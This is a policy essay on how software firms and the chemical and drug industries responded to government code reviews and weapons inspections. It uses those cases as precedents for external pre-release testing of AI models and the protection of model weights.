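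Microsoft's motive was largely commercial, since it had started to lose sales by keeping its source code secret. The head of Atlas said the lack of source code had made Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft products. Galli (2003), in *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program*, described the offer as an attempt to stop governments from moving to Linux, a competing operating system whose code anyone can read for free.

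By September 2004 the programme had about 30 signatories, including China, and Microsoft had extended it from Windows to Office, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004). Officials can now read the code for several products through a secure website. One agreement did lead to others, but there is little sign that Microsoft minded, since each new signatory was also a potential customer.

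IBM made a similar arrangement in 2015. Menn reported in *Why IBM lets certain countries, including China, review its source code* that the company let some governments read portions of its code in controlled rooms but not take it out. A person familiar with IBM's policy said China was one of them. Beijing had become more suspicious of American technology after Edward Snowden revealed US spying. The Chinese IT market was worth an estimated $136bn that year, according to eWeek's *IBM Brings Bluemix to China Amid Source Code Sharing Reports*, and IBM announced a new cloud service there in the same week. The timing suggests, but does not prove, a commercial motive. IBM defended the arrangement by citing Microsoft's existing programme as a precedent.

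### Russian reviews, and the companies that stopped them

Russia made software reviews a condition of selling many security products. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) found that Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee had agreed to them. The official purpose was to find backdoors that foreign spies might have hidden in the software. A company that refused could wait indefinitely for approval to sell in a market that analysts expected to be worth $18.4bn that year.

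The reviews often took place in "clean rooms", secure premises where reviewers could read the code but not copy or change it. SAP used a site in Germany, and McAfee used its own premises in the United States. The reviewers came from Russian testing firms, several of which had links to the military.

A clean room stops reviewers from leaving with a copy, but they can still remember a flaw. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that a testing firm called Echelon had reviewed HPE's ArcSight, which much of the US military relied on to detect attacks on its networks. Echelon's president said he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission. HPE said its close supervision had kept the product safe. But it hadn't told the Pentagon agency that maintained the networks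 about the review, and Shaheen (2017), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to complain.

Symantec, another security company, had stopped allowing source code reviews at the start of 2016. In *Symantec CEO says source code reviews pose unacceptable risk* (Volz and Schectman, 2017), its chief executive, Greg Clark, said the extra business wasn't worth the risk of losing customers' confidence. He also admitted that the decision was easier because Symantec sold little in Russia: "We don't have to say yes." This admission made the decision look less principled, so it is good evidence that the size of the market mattered. The security worry still seems genuine, because Symantec had objected specifically to Echelon's lack of independence from the Russian state and gave up approval for some of its business products by refusing.

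McAfee also ended its reviews in 2017 after separating from Intel, according to Reuters' *McAfee's Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017). Micro Focus, the British company that bought ArcSight, restricted reviews by "high-risk" governments. A company could therefore withdraw its consent, but reviewers would still know what they had already learned.

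Russia demanded more inspections while companies were agreeing to them. One defence agency reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, then carried out 28 reviews over roughly the next three years, an increase from fewer than one a year to about nine. Companies' willingness may have encouraged officials to ask for more. But Reuters' sources linked the increase to the breakdown in relations after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which would have made Russian officials suspicious of American software however companies had responded.

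There is less evidence that reviews led to harmful leaks. None of the officials who spoke to Reuters could name a hack that a review had made possible, and Clark had seen no "smoking gun". That is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence service that found a useful flaw would keep it secret. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the firm had found vulnerabilities in half the software it reviewed, so its staff evidently learned things an attacker could use.

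### A trade rule against compulsory disclosure

The United States has since used trade agreements to restrict such demands. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, bars a member country from demanding access to source code, or any algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting another member's company sell its software (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* links the rule to American complaints about forced technology transfer in China, which isn't a USMCA member.

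The rule still leaves governments considerable power to inspect source code. A regulator can demand it for a specific investigation or inspection, as long as the regulator guards against unauthorised disclosure, and the chapter containing the rule doesn't cover government procurement. If the same terms had applied to Russia, it couldn't have required reviews for ordinary imports, but it could still have required them for sales to its public sector, which were the reason HPE submitted ArcSight.

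The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* argues that the USMCA's rule on source code could impede the regulation of AI. The rule shouldn't affect black-box tests, which don't need source code. A law that required every developer to hand over its code before every launch would be more open to legal challenge, because it might be too general to count as a specific inspection. Model weights are a harder case, since programmers don't write them and lawyers could argue either way about whether they are an algorithm expressed in source code. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result of the agreement's 2026 review.

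### Why chemical companies supported inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors to factories whose products could be used to make them. The US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 190 companies, had campaigned for approval.

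Trade was part of the reason. The treaty restricted members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American companies would have lost business if the Senate had rejected it. At a hearing that month (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997), the association's president, Fred Webber, estimated the affected trade at $500m to $600m. That figure was shaky, as Webber had earlier applied it to exports alone when it also covered imports. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, objected that one pesticide made up more than half of another of the association's estimates. Even $600m would have equalled only about 1% of the industry's exports of over $60bn, so the trade restrictions alone probably weren't enough to win its support.

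In 1989, Will Carpenter of Monsanto warned that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". The industry's association then helped American negotiators write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly. By 1997, Webber said, Carpenter was a strong supporter of the treaty. Companies changed their position after the terms improved, which suggests that their early worry about secrets was sincere.

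The Chemical Weapons Convention was expected to place little burden on most companies. Officials estimated that about 2,000 plants would file reports, more than 90% of them on a three-page form, and that about 40 commercial sites a year would have a routine inspection. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who opposed the treaty, argued that big companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies was "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. His argument resembles Salop and Scheffman's theory that firms can gain by raising their rivals' costs. But smaller companies were also represented in the trade association backing the treaty, where a third of members had sales below $100m. Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, worried that visitors could copy its process just by seeing the production line and its temperatures.

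### How managed access protects a site

The treaty's main protection for secrets is managed access, in which the host country and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, told the senators how this would work in the United States. A company would tell the department which areas, procedures and information it wanted to protect, and the department would then negotiate limits with the inspectors. For a routine inspection, it could settle these in advance in a "facility agreement". A challenge inspection, which follows another country's accusation, leaves much less time to negotiate, but the accuser can't put its own inspector on the team.

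If a site refuses inspectors access, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions in some other way, as *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) explains. For example, a company that wanted to hide the layout of a reactor might keep inspectors out of the room and give them a sample of the reactor's output. The sample could show whether the plant was making a banned chemical without revealing how efficiently it made a legal one.

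Kathleen Bailey, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubted that managed access would stop a spy. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, a team took samples outside the building and worked out the propellant's ingredients and a lot about the process, all of which was classified. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to control what inspectors' equipment revealed. Bailey answered that an inspector could take a sample secretly, perhaps with a device disguised as a pen. Managed access, like a clean room, therefore works best when the inspectors are honest or the escorts are very watchful.

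### Why drug companies opposed visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspection. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Countries would declare relevant facilities every year and accept both investigations after an accusation and visits that required no accusation. Klotz and colleagues, some of whom worked for drug companies, reported that PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, supported the declarations and investigations but opposed the visits. Their co-authors from the Federation of American Scientists thought the visits were essential.

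Drug companies accepted investigations, the harsher kind of inspection, but refused visits, the milder kind. An investigation would need evidence of a violation and a vote by a council of member countries, so an innocent company would rarely face one, whereas visits would mostly affect innocent companies. Industry leaders quoted in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) called visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would put research and development at risk. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* reports that PhRMA also feared unwarranted damage to companies' reputations.

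Theft was a particular worry. A 1999 American bill, cited alongside Klotz and colleagues' article, warned that a single strain of bacteria could make up a large part of a company's investment and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

Drug companies already accepted factory inspections, in which regulators checked manufacturing standards, as part of selling medicines. The proposed visits would have exposed similar secrets to international inspectors without giving the companies access to a market in return.

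The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. In the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that inspection couldn't work for biology as it had for chemistry. He said that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of American sites were relevant, that almost any sizeable one could switch to weapons work, and that even the most intrusive visits wouldn't give inspectors reliable answers. He also warned that ordinary details such as a factory's capacity could reveal its profit potential, and that a company that hid them all might look guilty.

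A trial visit to a government-owned American facility supported part of this argument. Brown reports that the visitors learned only limited proprietary information, so the protections worked fairly well. But the visitors became more suspicious of the areas they couldn't enter, even though their hosts offered alternatives to entry. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors had a similar effect.

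Drug companies were only partly responsible for the rejection. Mahley also cited the risk to American research on defences against biological weapons, and other countries' demands for an end to export controls.

### The two industries compared

| | Chemical companies | Drug companies |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Some trade at risk if the US stayed out | Little apparent loss if the US stayed out |
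| Precedent | Helped to write the rules | Faced rules modelled on the chemical treaty |
| Secrecy | Inspectors could check for listed chemicals while the site hid other details | Inspectors couldn't get a clear answer even with deep access |
| Response | Supported inspection | Opposed visits without an accusation |

Secrecy probably explains more of the difference between how chemical and drug companies responded than market access does, because the trade at risk was a small share of chemical exports. A chemical company could satisfy an inspector without revealing much, but a drug company might reveal a valuable secret and still be under suspicion.

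The chemical industry's consent to inspection led to new demands on drug companies. Klotz and colleagues found that the draft biological protocol had nearly identical rules on managed access to those in the chemical treaty, and Mahley said negotiators had cited that treaty as a model more than any other. Drug companies therefore had to respond to a procedure that chemical companies had designed for their own plants. A company that sets a precedent may have little reason to consider how it will affect other industries.

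Demands on chemical companies seem to have been more stable. The production thresholds in Brown's slides, such as 30 tonnes for some chemicals and 200 for others, match those that senators discussed in 1997, though the slides don't show whether inspections became more frequent. When Mahley rejected the biological protocol, he cited no theft of secrets from a chemical plant, though he had good reason to mention any. But the chemical treaty had been in force for only four years, and a company that lost a secret might not know or might not want to say so.

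Some people in the drug industry later looked for a compromise. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, and presented the chemical industry as the example to follow.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An inspector can test for a listed chemical, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a model might do. In this respect, AI resembles biology more than chemistry. Managed access depends on finding another way to answer the inspector's question. That is feasible if the question is whether a model can complete a particular cyberattack, but much harder if the question is whether the model is safe.

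A copied model can also be worth far more than what someone learns by seeing a factory. Someone who learned Dixie Chemical's temperatures would still need a chemical plant to use them, and someone who memorised part of Windows would still be far from having a product. A thief with a frontier model's weights could run the model on rented computers almost immediately. The stolen bacterial strain is the closest parallel, because a thief could also grow more of it, but regulators would still have to approve any medicine made with it.

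This is a strong reason for an AI developer to keep its weights on machines it controls, with the kinds of protection that outside evaluators already accept, but a poor reason to refuse a black-box test, in which officials never hold the weights. Such a test gives officials less information about how a product works than Microsoft offered Russia in 2003.

Testing before release exposes a company's next product, which the older inspections mostly did not. Microsoft let governments see some test versions of Office, but Russian reviewers generally looked at software that was ready to sell, and chemical inspectors visited working factories. A competitor that learned what those reviewers or inspectors saw would find out little about future products.

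The US government's role has changed too. In 2017, American officials told Reuters that they had warned companies about the Russian reviews but usually had no legal power to stop them. By September 2026, when the White House reportedly made its request about British testers, the government had already shown that it could stop an AI company's exports. HPE received bad publicity and a senator's complaint for accepting inspection abroad, but Anthropic had reason to fear that it could lose its foreign customers if it did the same.
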